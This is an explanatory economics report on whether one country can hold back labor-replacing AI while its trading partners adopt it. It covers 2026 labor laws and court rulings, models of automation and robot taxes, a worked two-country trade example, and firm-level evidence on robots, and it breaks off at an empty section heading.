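# Can one country hold back labor-replacing AI under trade competition?

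## What restraint means and when it is stable

Suppose a country passes a law requiring companies to have people answer all customer-service calls, while its trading partners let AI systems answer theirs. At first, the agents keep their jobs. But banks, airlines and retailers in that country now pay more for each call than their foreign rivals do. Some will look for call centers abroad. Others will lose customers to cheaper competitors, and nearly all will have a reason to ask the government for relief. Whether the law lasts, and whether the agents still have work if it does, depends on trade as much as on labor law.

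A restraint on labor-replacing AI is a national rule or tax that makes firms use less of that AI than they otherwise would. Limits on building powerful AI systems are a separate policy, and a country could adopt either without the other.

### Replacing workers and assisting them

Labor-replacing AI does tasks that paid workers did, as distinct from AI that makes those workers more productive. The distinction is hard to write into a statute because the same software can do both. For example, a program that drafts answers for call-center agents assists them, since each agent still talks to the customer. But if each agent can now handle twice as many calls, the company needs half as many agents for the same volume. Whether it lets any of them go depends on whether lower costs bring in more calls, which an inspector cannot determine by examining the program.

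Companies also shed jobs by not hiring. California's legislators tried to address this in 2026 while drafting Senate Bill 951, a law on layoff notices whose successive versions appear in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). An early draft required employers to notify the state when they cut or stopped hiring "due to" the adoption of AI. The wording then became "directly and primarily due to" and later "caused in whole by," a test few employers would meet, since hiring decisions seldom have a single cause. The legislature eventually dropped the hiring notice and ordered a study of the subject, due by January 1, 2028. A law that depends on the cause of a job loss needs reliable data on when, where and how these technologies contribute to layoffs and hiring freezes, which policymakers lack, according to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft.

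### Forms of restraint

The bluntest form of restraint is a ban on AI in certain work, or a human-staffing rule like the one for call centers. Either one requires employers to use people regardless of cost.

An automation tax, which is a tax on using machines or software in place of workers, raises the price of automating but leaves the choice to the firm. A token tax, the version in some recent bills, applies to the use of AI models, measured by the units of text or data they process or by what customers pay for them. Where AI is much cheaper than labor, a percentage tax has to be very large to change a firm's decision. In a hypothetical example, a call costs $5 with a human agent and 50 cents with AI, for equal quality. A 20 percent tax raises the AI price to only 60 cents, so the firm still uses AI. If *w* is the cost of the human and *a* the cost of the AI for the same task, the firm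 becomes indifferent only at a tax rate of *w*/*a* − 1, or 900 percent here. If the AI cost falls to 5 cents, the necessary rate rises to 9,900 percent, whereas a flat charge per call would need to rise only from $4.50 to $4.95.

Limits on dismissal make it costly or slow for a company to remove its current employees, but the company can still automate the posts of those who retire or resign. A new company has no staff to dismiss, so it can use AI from its first day.

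The mildest form of restraint is to withdraw subsidies for automation, as South Korea did when it cut its tax credits for such investment. This removes an incentive to automate without adding one to employ workers. Firms use less AI than they would with the subsidy, though perhaps no less than they would with neither a subsidy nor a tax.

### Two ways to fail

A restraint is stable when the government has no strong reason to drop it and it still protects the jobs it was meant to protect. The government may repeal it because prices rise, exporters complain or a trading partner threatens tariffs. A restraint can also stay in force and be obeyed while the jobs disappear, for example if most call center work moves abroad.

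Only tradable work can leave in this way. Work is tradable if people or machines in one country can do it for buyers in another, as with customer support but not haircuts. Leakage is the share of the AI work prevented at home that companies have AI do abroad instead. If the law keeps AI from handling 10 million calls a year, and companies route 6 million of them to AI call centers overseas, leakage is 60 percent. That figure excludes calls that go to human agents in lower-wage countries, although domestic agents would lose jobs that way too. Displacement is the broader term for the loss of a worker's job or tasks to either a machine or a foreign competitor, so a restraint with low leakage could still fail to protect workers from displacement.

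Anyone can see when a law is repealed, but it is harder to judge whether a law still in force is protecting jobs. That depends on how many jobs would exist without the law, which nobody can observe. Suppose a country has 100,000 agents when the law passes and 55,000 five years later. If only 40,000 would have remained without the law, it has protected 15,000 of the 60,000 jobs at risk, even though 45,000 were lost.

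Fixing one of the two failures can also make the other worse. A company that can send its calls abroad has little reason to lobby for repeal, so a law with this loophole may last for years. If the government closes the loophole, the company bears the full cost at home and lobbies harder for repeal.

### What counts as losing out

The warning that a country will "lose out" by holding back AI can refer to at least four different things.

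One yardstick is real income, or what the country's earnings will buy. Two ideas from trade theory matter here, and the first is comparative advantage. A country has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its partner does. Suppose an hour of work yields either 12 answered calls or 6 designed web pages in country A, and either 8 calls or 2 pages in country B. A is better at both, but it gives up half a page for each call, while B gives up only a quarter of a page. B therefore has the comparative advantage in calls and gains by selling them to A. Now suppose AI raises A's output to 60 calls an hour. A then gives up only a tenth of a page per call, so the advantage in calls passes to A, although nothing in B has changed. B now has the comparative advantage in web pages. It still has something to sell, but its call-center agents may not be able to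 design web pages, and that work may pay less.

The other idea is the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to the price of its imports. If AI halves the world price of an hour of customer support, a country that exports support must sell twice as many hours to buy the same amount of imported fuel. A country that imports support gains from the lower price, whether or not it lets its own companies use AI.

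Of the remaining yardsticks, jobs and wages show how much of the country's income reaches people who work. Export share shows which country hosts the business, and the tax base shows which government collects tax from it. Relative power compares the country's economy with its rivals'. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 1 percent a year while the other grows at 4 percent, the slower one will produce about 43 percent of their combined output after ten years. It will still be richer than it was, which might satisfy a finance ministry but would not satisfy a defense ministry.

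A country can therefore do worse by one measure and better by another. The call-center law might raise agents' wages while slightly lowering average real income by making services more expensive. Or it might do no visible harm to income but cause the country to lose an export industry. Much disagreement about restraint comes from people using different measures, and evidence about one measure cannot settle an argument about another.

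### Three kinds of country

A large AI producer (the United States is the main example) earns income from the AI that other countries use. If it restrains AI at home, its technology companies can still sell abroad, and the profits and taxes from those sales offset part of what its other industries lose. But it also has the most relative power to lose.

Companies in the European Union buy much of their AI from foreign suppliers, so each task that moves from a European worker to a model sends some money out of the bloc. The EU's advantage is the size of its market, since foreign firms will accept many conditions to sell there.

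Other countries export digitally delivered services, which are sold over computer networks and include support, translation, coding and design. The Philippines and India are the leading examples. *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines* (Ferrer, 2026) puts the Philippine outsourcing industry at 1.57 million workers in 2023 and 7.4 percent of gross domestic product. It also cites an International Labour Organization estimate that 89 percent of the industry's jobs face a high risk of automation. These figures are second-hand, and a high risk of automation is not a forecast of job losses. World Bank studies summarized in Asian Journal's *AI could lift productivity but pressure routine BPO work, World Bank says* (2026) point to higher productivity for Philippine companies but less value in routine, rules-based work.

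The customers of such a country live elsewhere. The Philippines can require its call centers to employ people, but it cannot require an American bank to buy their services. The industry seems to have concluded that it cannot rely on adding jobs. Jack Madrid, the outgoing head of its trade association, described a strategy that has moved from adding headcount to building AI skills and higher-value work, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026).

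### Measures in force or proposed by late 2026

Governments had by then begun to legislate on AI and jobs. The legislation is mostly narrower than the protection from replacement that headlines often described.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed four workplace laws on September 30, 2026 (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). Two of them restrict surveillance, such as AI that infers workers' emotions, and do not address replacement. Under the third, Senate Bill 947, an employer can't discipline or dismiss a worker on the output of an automated system alone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information. The law takes effect on July 1, 2027, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). It regulates who decides on a dismissal, so a manager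 who personally decides to replace a whole department with AI does not violate it.

Senate Bill 951 is more relevant. California already required 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, defined as 50 or more employees within 30 days at an establishment that employs at least 75. Under the new law, if AI or other automation replacing jobs caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part," the notice must also give the number and type of jobs lost, the functions the employer will automate and the kind of technology involved. Earlier drafts would have required 90 days' notice and, at employers with more than 100 workers, given displaced staff a right of first bid on other positions, but the legislature removed both provisions. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed even the remaining duty to disclose, along with Senate Bill 947, citing compliance costs and potential penalties. The disclosures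 may still be useful because they would supply some of the data that the Assembly's analysts found missing.

One other law in Newsom's package does limit replacement itself. According to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), this human-staffing rule bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. We can learn little about trade from it because licensing already keeps most foreign competitors out of California's courts.

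In China, the first limits on replacing workers with AI came from the courts. In the leading case, a Hangzhou technology company hired a man surnamed Zhou in November 2022 to check the output of AI models for 25,000 yuan a month. When language models later took over the checking, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan, and when he refused, it dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances." The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that AI replacement is not such a change, because the phrase typically refers to events such as relocation or a merger, and ruled the dismissal unlawful, according to *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). A Beijing arbitration panel had reached the same result for a map-data worker named Liu. The reasoning, according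 to Caixin Global's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026), is that adopting AI is a business choice, so the company cannot pass its risk to the employee. French law, by contrast, lists technological change among the grounds for economic dismissal, as Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal* notes.

These rulings limit dismissal but do not stop a company from using AI, and Zhou's employer could go on doing so. In effect, they put a price on replacing a current employee. Zhou rejected as too low a sum equal to about twelve and a half months of his salary. A company that saves the whole salary would recover that sum in little more than a year, so the rulings only weakly restrain a firm that plans further ahead than that.

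Chinese officials have since gone beyond dismissal. In June 2026 *Workers' Daily*, the newspaper of the state-run union federation, called for a "dam" to protect labor rights and argued that the market alone should not govern automation aimed solely at cutting jobs (Stanciuc, *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections*, 2026). The editorial was not binding, but in October the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines that take up part of the idea. The guidelines favor AI in hazardous work and in sectors short of labor, and call for careful management of "the scope, pace, and intensity" of its use in labor-intensive industries (Yicai Global, *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*, 2026). They also direct officials to assess the risk to jobs before approving high-impact AI projects (Zhang and Fan, *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From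 AI Job Losses*, 2026).

This measure comes closest of any that year to a general restraint on replacement. But it is guidance, and it leaves local officials to decide what careful management means. The same document calls for faster work on "AI Plus," the national program to spread AI through the economy. A provincial government that wants growth can cite it to justify approving almost any project.

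The Philippine proposals remain bills. Senator Erwin Tulfo's, filed in November 2026, would amend the Labor Code to require employers to give six months' notice and attempt reskilling before an AI-related layoff, and to provide higher separation pay if the layoff goes ahead (Newsbytes.PH, *Tulfo seeks six-month notice, reskilling before AI-related layoffs*, 2026). *From principles to practice* (Ferrer and Tupaz, 2026) discusses two House bills that take the form of an AI bill of rights. Tulfo's bill would make replacement slower and more expensive, and it would require more of employers than California does. But it would apply only to Philippine employers. If a foreign client cancels its contract and gives the calls to an AI system at home, the Philippine company loses the work even if it gives its workers six months' notice.

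## The domestic case for restraint

Holding back labor-replacing AI has an economic cost even in a country that doesn't trade, because people keep spending time on work that machines could do cheaply. A government has reason to accept that cost only if the restraint brings a larger benefit. The size of that benefit determines how much pressure from abroad the restraint can withstand.

Economists have offered two kinds of reason for restraint. The corrective reason is that competing firms automate more than is good even for themselves, so restraint would make both owners and workers better off. The redistributive reason is that, although AI raises total income, too little of that income reaches the workers AI replaces. A government acting for the redistributive reason has to compare restraint with other ways of helping those workers, such as paying them.

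### Why competing firms might automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes the corrective argument, which starts from the fact that workers are also customers. Its model has an industry of *N* identical firms, each deciding what share of its positions to automate with AI. Automating a position saves the firm the wage minus the cost of the AI. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and each further task costs more to integrate, so they usually stop short of automating everything.

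A laid-off worker recovers only part of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, so the worker spends less and the industry loses some sales. All *N* firms sell at the same price, so they share this loss equally. The firm that made the layoff keeps the full cost saving but bears only 1/*N* of the lost sales. It keeps automating until automating the next position would save less than the integration cost plus its own share of the loss. If the firms decided jointly, they would count the whole loss and stop sooner.

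Firms over-automate even when they foresee that layoffs will reduce their sales. A firm that holds back still loses sales through its rivals' layoffs, and it forgoes the savings from automating. Automating is more profitable whatever the others do, so each member of a voluntary agreement to hold back would have a reason to break it. A monopolist would not over-automate, because it would bear the whole loss itself. The problem is therefore worst in industries with many competitors.

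### The corrective tax in numbers

A tax on each automated position can close the gap. The firm already bears 1/*N* of the lost spending, so the tax has to cover the rest:

tax per position = ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), where ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

Here ℓ is the spending the industry loses when one worker is laid off, *w* is the wage, η is the share of the lost wage that the worker recovers, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products.

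In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, there are seven firms, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, and workers recover 30 percent of the income they lose and spend half their income on the industry's products. At a wage of $50,000, a layoff removes $35,000 of income and $17,500 of spending on those products. The firm that lays off the worker loses $2,500 of that spending and its six rivals together lose $15,000, so the corrective tax is $15,000. The AI also costs $15,000, so the tax doubles the price of automating a position. With the illustration's integration costs, each firm automates 65 percent of its positions without the tax and 35 percent with it.

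Owners also benefit from restraint. Compared with using no AI, automation adds about $3,060 of profit per original position when every firm automates 35 percent, but only about $810 when every firm automates 65 percent. Firms keep the larger gain only if the government returns the tax revenue to them in amounts that do not depend on how much each one automates.

In the example, it is still best to automate about a third of positions, because AI saves $35,000 per position and removes only $17,500 of spending. A ban would maximize the firms' joint profit only if AI saved no more than the spending it removed, which would require AI to cost at least $32,500 per position. Cheaper AI therefore weakens the case for a ban. If AI were free, the best share of positions to automate would rise from 35 to 65 percent, though the corrective tax would stay at $15,000 because it does not depend on the price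 of AI.

A tax on profits would not have the same effect, because a firm that keeps a fixed fraction of its profit still does best by maximizing it. A basic income paid from general revenue would not either, because it adds to sales but does not change what a firm gains by automating one more position. Retraining would help. If it let workers recover 65 percent of their lost wages instead of 30, the corrective tax would fall by half to $7,500, and with full recovery no tax would be needed.

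### What the result depends on

The argument depends on the lost spending not coming back. The savings from automation go to owners, who in the basic model spend none of them on the industry's products. If owners spend some of the money there, over-automation shrinks but usually does not disappear.

Falling interest rates could remove the case for a corrective tax. Owners save more of their income than workers do, and in an economy without frictions the extra saving pushes interest rates down until somebody else borrows the money and spends it. Total demand is then unchanged, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the tax would not be justified. They defend it for times when rates are already near zero and cannot fall further, or when displaced workers cannot borrow against future earnings. The second condition is common, since few lenders will lend against wages from a job the borrower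 has not yet found. The first depends on the state of the economy, so a tax justified by it alone would have to be lifted whenever rates had room to fall.

The calculation also leaves out what customers gain from lower prices. In the basic model, AI and people produce the same amount, so a fall in spending lowers the price of the industry's goods without reducing their quantity. Firms lose revenue, but customers who still have an income gain the same amount from cheaper goods. Counting that gain would support a smaller tax.

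Nobody has yet observed the effect. Its distinctive sign would be profits falling across an industry while its firms laid off workers and cut costs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say displacement has not reached the scale needed to produce this. By the count they cite, US employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and attributed roughly 55,000 of them to AI.

### Foreign customers and foreign rivals

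The model treats spending from outside the industry's own workforce as a fixed sum. This spending raises profits, but layoffs do not reduce it, so it does not affect how much firms automate or the tax needed to correct them. For an industry that sells only abroad, λ in the formula is zero, and so is the tax. When a Philippine call center that serves American banks lays off an agent, for example, the other call centers lose no customers. Nearby shops would still lose some trade, which a model of a single industry leaves out. Even so, the argument for a corrective tax is weakest for export industries, where foreign competition is strongest.

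Foreign rivals reduce the benefit in another way. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that when only *M* of the *N* firms agree to act together, the group takes account of only *M*/*N* of the lost spending. The same reasoning applies to a government that cares only about the profits of its own country's firms. Its best tax is ℓ(*M* − 1)/*N*. With three of the seven firms at home, that comes to $5,000 per position instead of $15,000, because four of the firms whose sales the tax protects are foreign. This assumes that the work stays in the country, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a tax in one country could push AI use offshore.

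### Taxing robots to narrow wage gaps

All these taxes are chosen only to maximize profits. A government that also valued wages would want less automation, and in the model a ban can then be the best policy. With the proportions above and all seven firms at home, the government would forbid AI entirely once it gave wages a third of the weight and profits two-thirds. But the government in this calculation has only one tool and cannot pay displaced workers, so it has to keep them employed. Real governments have income taxes and benefits, so the redistributive case for restraint depends on the limits of those tools.

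*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2018) examines whether a government should tax robots when it can't set a separate tax for each kind of worker. If it could, it would have no reason to tax robots, because it could let firms produce as cheaply as possible and compensate the people who lost. In practice, a machinist and a teacher with the same income face the same tax schedule, even if robots threaten only the machinist. A small tax on robots can then be worthwhile, because it raises demand for the workers robots replace and so narrows wage gaps before income tax.

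Their formula measures what one more robot costs the government through its effect on wages. Suppose the robot widens wage gaps, and the government adjusts the income tax so that people at every level of the wage distribution are as well off as before. People then work less, and the government collects less revenue. The right tax on the robot equals that lost revenue. It is higher if robots widen wage gaps more, income tax rates are higher, or people change their hours more readily when their pay changes. The formula doesn't require anyone to decide how much an extra dollar is worth to a poor person compared with a rich one. But where the income tax redistributes less than a government would like, the formula can leave out a reason to tax robots more.

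For the wage effects, Costinot and Werning used estimates of how industrial robots changed pay across local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. The resulting tax is 1 percent of the robot's price if hours worked respond weakly to pay and 3.7 percent if they respond strongly. The same method applied to Chinese imports gives a tariff of 0.03 to 0.11 percent. Robots and Chinese imports had similar estimated effects on wages, but the United States spent about nine times as much on the imports, so each dollar of imports widened wage gaps less. This argument therefore supports almost no protection for workers displaced by imports.

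The sums are also small. Labor earnings in the United States were about 245 times spending on robots, or roughly $200 spent on robots for each worker who earned $50,000. A 3.7 percent tax on that $200 would raise about $7.50.

The tax also doesn't necessarily grow as machines improve. In a simple example, Costinot and Werning find that the best tax falls as machines get cheaper, even though inequality rises and even if the government cares only about the worst-off. More generally, they show that technological progress raises welfare as long as the government can tax the new technology and sets its taxes well, so a ban would not be justified under those conditions.

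### Why the tax fades or disappears

The same reasoning leads to a temporary robot tax in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017). In the model, robots can replace workers in routine jobs but make workers in non-routine jobs more productive. The government wants to support routine workers but can observe only incomes. If the support is generous, better-paid non-routine workers may cut their hours until they earn as little as routine workers, so that they receive it too. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between the two groups, which makes cutting hours less attractive and lets the government give routine workers more.

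People in the model choose an occupation before they start work and cannot change it later, so the tax helps those who are stuck in routine jobs when robots become cheap. Generous support for routine work would draw people who have yet to choose into jobs that are disappearing. The government offers these people less and relies on higher pay in non-routine jobs to attract them, so it no longer needs the tax. The best tax rate is 5.1 percent in the decade that begins in 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the one after that. It then falls to zero as the last of the stuck workers retire. The US tax system already taxed robots at an effective rate of about 1.8 percent after the 2017 tax reform.

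The schedule depends on a promise that later governments would be tempted to break. In 2048 some people will again be in routine jobs and unable to switch, and the government could help them by taxing robots again. But if young people expect that, they have less reason to avoid routine work. A temporary restraint could therefore prove hard to end, whereas the usual worry is that restraint is hard to maintain.

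*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026) finds that the best robot tax rate is zero in its main case, where automation equipment becomes 50 percent more productive. The paper models a US economy of skilled workers, unskilled workers and owners of capital. The government tries one tax at a time and pays any extra revenue to the unskilled. A low robot tax helps unskilled workers, but it also discourages investment in machines, and in the long run the losses to skilled workers and owners outweigh the gain. The best rate is 0.2 percent if productivity rises by 150 percent, and 1 percent if it rises by 200 percent.

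In Nakatani and Miyamoto's model, the tax that performs best is a consumption tax of 66.8 percent, though they warn readers not to take that rate as a literal recommendation. An earlier version of the paper also ranked the consumption tax first but favored cutting it to 3.8 percent, so the best rate depends on how the model is set up. In both versions, the robot tax rate in the main case is zero.

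This is consistent with the case for the temporary tax. Nakatani and Miyamoto compare the economy before automation with the economy long after it. They leave out the years between, the only ones in which Rebelo and colleagues find the tax worthwhile.

### AI that can do most tasks

Apart from the corrective model, this research supports a tax of a few percent, a temporary tax or none at all. Someone who expects AI to replace most work can fairly object that the research describes a different technology. Costinot and Werning relied on data about industrial robots, of which the United States had little more than one per thousand workers in 2007. Nakatani and Miyamoto include AI in their definition of automation equipment, but their measure of how easily it replaces workers comes from an estimate for robots. Rebelo and colleagues fitted their model to US wages and occupations between 1987 and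 2017, so it covers any technology that replaced routine work but not AI that does non-routine work. The corrective model is about AI, but its numbers are only illustrative.

Some results do change in the direction this reply suggests. The best robot tax in Nakatani and Miyamoto rises toward 10 percent when machines can replace unskilled workers very easily. The schedule in Rebelo and colleagues assumes that young people can move into work that machines do not do. If AI took over that work too, switching occupations would help them little.

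Other results weaken the case for a tax. The tax formula in Costinot and Werning depends on gaps between wages, not on their level. If AI cut everyone's wages by the same proportion, the formula would give a tax of zero, however much income had passed from workers to owners. A robot tax helps routine workers only while firms still employ them. In the simpler version of their model, Rebelo and colleagues find that the best rate is zero once automation is complete.

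Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach a similar conclusion about an economy in which AI does nearly all the work. The savings are then so large that firms would automate everything even if they decided jointly, so an automation tax would have nothing to correct. They recommend a tax on profits to fund a basic income, which addresses the remaining problem of distribution. More capable AI can therefore strengthen the case for restraint while many people still do work it could take over, then remove that case once AI does nearly all the work. The government's main task at that point is to tax the owners' profits, which it can do only if those profits do not move to a country with lower taxes.

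## Prices, exports and income when others adopt

A country that holds back labor-replacing AI while its trading partners adopt it can become poorer or richer, depending mostly on whether those partners use AI to make what the country sells or what it buys. An example with two countries and two goods shows how this works, and how large the domestic benefit of restraint must be to outweigh the income the country gives up.

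### Two countries and two goods

Home and Foreign each have 100 hours of labor, and people in both countries spend half their income on services and half on manufactures. Home needs one hour to produce a service and two to produce a manufactured good. Foreign needs two hours for a service and one for a manufactured good. A country's welfare is the square root of the product of the two quantities it consumes, so doubling both quantities doubles its welfare.

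Without trade, Home would divide its hours equally and produce 50 services and 25 manufactured goods, giving it a welfare of √(50 × 25), or 35.4. With trade, Home makes only services and Foreign makes only manufactured goods, 100 of each. Since people spend equal amounts on the two goods, one service exchanges for one manufactured good. Home keeps 50 services and trades the other 50 for manufactured goods, so it consumes 50 of each. Home and Foreign each have a welfare of 50.

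Now suppose AI makes Foreign four times as productive in manufactures, which Home imports. Foreign produces 400 manufactured goods, and their price falls to a quarter of a service. Home still sells 50 services but now gets 200 manufactured goods for them. Its welfare doubles to √(50 × 200), or 100, although it uses no AI, and its service workers keep their jobs.

If the fourfold gain comes instead in services, which Home exports, Home loses its gains from trade. Foreign now needs only half an hour to produce a service, so it gives up half a manufactured good for each one. Home gives up the same amount, so neither country has a comparative advantage. If Home charges more than half a manufactured good, Foreign's workers will produce the service themselves, so the price of Home's export halves. Home consumes 50 services and 25 manufactured goods, the same as it would without trade. Its welfare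 falls to 35.4, while Foreign's rises to 70.7.

Smaller gains do less harm. A twofold gain does none, because Foreign would then give up one manufactured good to produce a service itself, the same amount it already trades for one of Home's. With a threefold gain, Home's welfare falls to 40.8, but all its workers are still in services. They work the same hours and sell the same number of services at a lower price, so employment figures alone would not show the loss.

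With an eightfold gain, Foreign gives up only a quarter of a manufactured good to produce a service, so the comparative advantage in services passes to Foreign and Home switches to manufactures. Home produces 50 manufactured goods, keeps 25 and trades the rest for 100 services. Its welfare returns to √(25 × 100), or 50, but all its service workers have moved to manufacturing. Restricting AI in Home would not have protected their service jobs.

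### How large the benefit of restraint must be

If Home also adopts the AI and matches the fourfold gain in services, it produces 400 services and Foreign returns to making only manufactures. Home then consumes 200 services and 50 manufactured goods, and its welfare is 100. Its welfare would be the same if Home alone adopted, since Foreign makes only manufactures in either case.

Let *D* be the social cost to Home of adopting, in the same units as welfare. It stands for the harm to displaced workers and anything else that makes the government want restraint. Leaving aside any such cost in Foreign, the four possible outcomes are:

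| Who uses AI in services | Home's welfare | Foreign's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 50 | 50 |
| Only Foreign | 35.4 | 70.7 |
| Only Home | 100 − *D* | 100 |
| Both countries | 100 − *D* | 100 |

Whatever Foreign does, Home should adopt if *D* is below 50 and hold back if *D* is above 64.6. Between those two numbers, Home should hold back only if Foreign does too. Someone who argues that a country should restrain AI only if its rivals do is, in effect, assuming that *D* falls in this fairly narrow range. Most of the cost of restraint when Foreign adopts, 50 of the 64.6, is income that Home would forgo even without foreign competition.

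Home's restraint also gives Foreign a reason to adopt. Foreign gains 20.7 from using AI in services if Home holds back, but nothing if Home adopts, because Foreign then buys its services from Home. So a government can't assume that other countries will follow its example, even if they initially have no interest in automating the same work.

The threshold of 64.6 optimistically assumes that restraint spares Home all of *D*. After the fourfold gain, both countries produce services at the same relative cost, so even a small cost of trading across the border would lead each to produce its own services. Home would then need 50 hours of service work instead of 100. If *D* consists of harm to displaced service workers, and half of them would lose their jobs to foreign competition even with restraint, then restraint avoids only half of *D* and the threshold doubles.

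### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that nobody is ever unemployed. When Home loses its advantage in services, its workers start making manufactured goods at once and are as good at it as anyone else. Home recovers after the eightfold gain because of this assumption. If 30 percent of the former service workers never found other work, Home would produce 35 manufactured goods instead of 50, and its welfare would be 35, slightly lower than after the fourfold gain.

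AI in the example also makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. Home loses no jobs when it adopts AI because people consume four times as many services, which keeps every service worker busy. Demand for some services, such as bank call centers, is unlikely to grow that much. If AI replaced service workers, Home could still produce 400 services, but much of the income would go to the owners of the AI. The total of 100 would not show whether workers received any of it, so *D* would have to include their loss. Who receives the income also depends on where the owners are and whether their capital can move.

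Under restraint, Home is affected the same way whether AI in Foreign assists workers or replaces them, because the price of Home's services falls by the same amount in both cases.

Real economies also produce thousands of goods, and many services are not tradable. A country usually exports several things, and AI may affect only some of them. The swings are therefore smaller than in the example, and a country can gain as an importer and lose as an exporter from the same technology. In the example, Home either adopts AI or does without it, but in practice a Home company might be able to buy the AI service from a supplier abroad.

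### Samuelson's argument about progress abroad

In *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, written during the earlier dispute over outsourcing American office work to Asia, Samuelson (2004) used a similar example. He imagined a United States that was on average ten times as productive as China, which had ten times as many workers. When China became four times as productive in the good it exported, American income per person doubled. When China improved enough in the good the United States exported to erase the difference in relative costs, American income per person halved, leaving the country no better off than without trade.

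Samuelson showed that a country as a whole can lose permanently when a trading partner becomes good at producing what the country used to sell. In his example, high-school graduates in South Dakota answered his questions about a credit card from a New York bank, until the bank laid them off and moved the calls to a unit in Bombay. Contrary to the standard reassurance, Americans' gains from cheaper services need not exceed the laid-off workers' losses. The country's loss comes through lower real wages, since his model, too, has no lasting unemployment.

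The loss looks less contrived in a version with three goods. Both countries initially produce the third good, and China's productivity in it only doubles. The United States then stops making the good and imports it, and American income falls by 20.6 percent. Trade grows in this version but disappears in the simpler one, so growing trade does not prove that a country is gaining from it.

Lohr (2004) reported in *An Elder Challenges Outsourcing's Orthodoxy* that Samuelson, an 89-year-old Nobel laureate, aimed the paper at some of the most prominent defenders of globalization, including Alan Greenspan, Gregory Mankiw and Jagdish Bhagwati. Bhagwati, Arvind Panagariya and T.N. Srinivasan soon replied in a paper that Econlib (2004) discussed that September. They treated outsourcing as an ordinary form of trade, with the usual gains.

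The two sides were partly answering different questions. Samuelson asked whether foreign progress can make a country poorer, and it can. That does not settle whether the country should respond by trading less. In the two-country example, Home would have a welfare of 35.4 if it closed its border. This is no better than what it gets by trading after Foreign's fourfold gain in services, and well below the 50 it gets by trading after the eightfold gain. Samuelson did not recommend protection, and warned that democracies defending themselves in this way often end up "gratuitously shooting" themselves in the foot.

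His argument applies to restraint on AI, except that a country restraining AI can usually avoid the loss of income. In his model, the United States could do nothing about its loss because China's progress did not make American workers more productive. A country that restrains AI usually has access to the same technology as its competitors and could recover the income by adopting it, though adoption may not save the jobs.

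Samuelson thought his most important omission was treating all workers in a country as alike. In reality, the same change can help owners and skilled workers while lowering everyone else's wages. The winners might gain enough to compensate the losers, but he saw no reason to be satisfied with that if nobody expected them to pay. Governments that restrain AI for redistributive reasons have the same concern.

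### Firms whose competitors bought robots

These models describe whole countries, but the warning that a country will lose out often rests on what happens to companies. The best evidence on companies comes from industrial robots, mostly before 2020, and shows that firms that bought robots grew and their competitors shrank.

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) studied French manufacturers in *Competing with Robots*. At firms that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, hours worked rose by 10.9 percent. But a 20-percentage-point rise in robot use came with a 3.2 percent fall in industry-wide employment, according to MIT News's account of the study. Robots lowered the adopters' costs, and these firms expanded by taking business from competitors whose costs had not fallen.

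Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021), in *Robots and Firms*, followed Spanish manufacturers over a much longer period, from 1990 to 2016. In an earlier version of the study, they found that firms that adopted robots raised output by 20 to 25 percent within four years and employment by about 10 percent. Labor's share of these firms' costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. In a summary for VoxEU, they reported that firms without robots lost 10 percent of their jobs when robot users' share of an industry's sales rose from zero to half. The firms without robots also lost output and were less likely to survive.

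More recent US evidence shows a similar effect for firms but a milder one for the industry. *Robots and Work* compares US manufacturing plants that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022 with similar plants that did not. Employment at the adopters rose by about 15 percent relative to the others. Plants without robots lost about as many workers as the adopters gained, so total industry employment barely changed.

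In all these studies, the adopters and their competitors were in the same country, so the country lost jobs at some firms but gained some at others. If a country prevented all its firms from automating while foreign competitors automated, it would lose jobs and the gains would go abroad. As a rough illustration, suppose foreign firms make half the sales in an industry and all of them automate. If the Spanish estimate applied across borders, domestic firms would lose a tenth of their jobs to competition.

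The firm-level findings may not apply so neatly to a whole country. The Spanish firms that bought robots were already doing better than the rest, and although the study adjusts for this, no adjustment is perfect. Also, a company that loses orders still has to pay the going wage, but when a large part of a country's export sector loses orders, wages or the currency tend to fall, which helps the country recover by making its other exports more competitive. This is how Home's workers end up in manufacturing in the two-country example. The firm studies are therefore a better guide to what happens in one restrained industry than to what happens to national income.

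There is less evidence on AI and exports. One estimate, from several years before chatbots, found that international exports through eBay rose by 17.5 percent when the site began translating listings automatically. Fortune (2026) cited the finding in an article on why call centers abroad might benefit from AI. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that labor is easier to trade across countries when language is less of a barrier. If so, AI exposes more kinds of work to foreign competition, including competition from human workers. A law that kept AI out of a country's call centers would not stop foreign agents from using AI to overcome a language barrier and win the work.

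### Call centers after 2023

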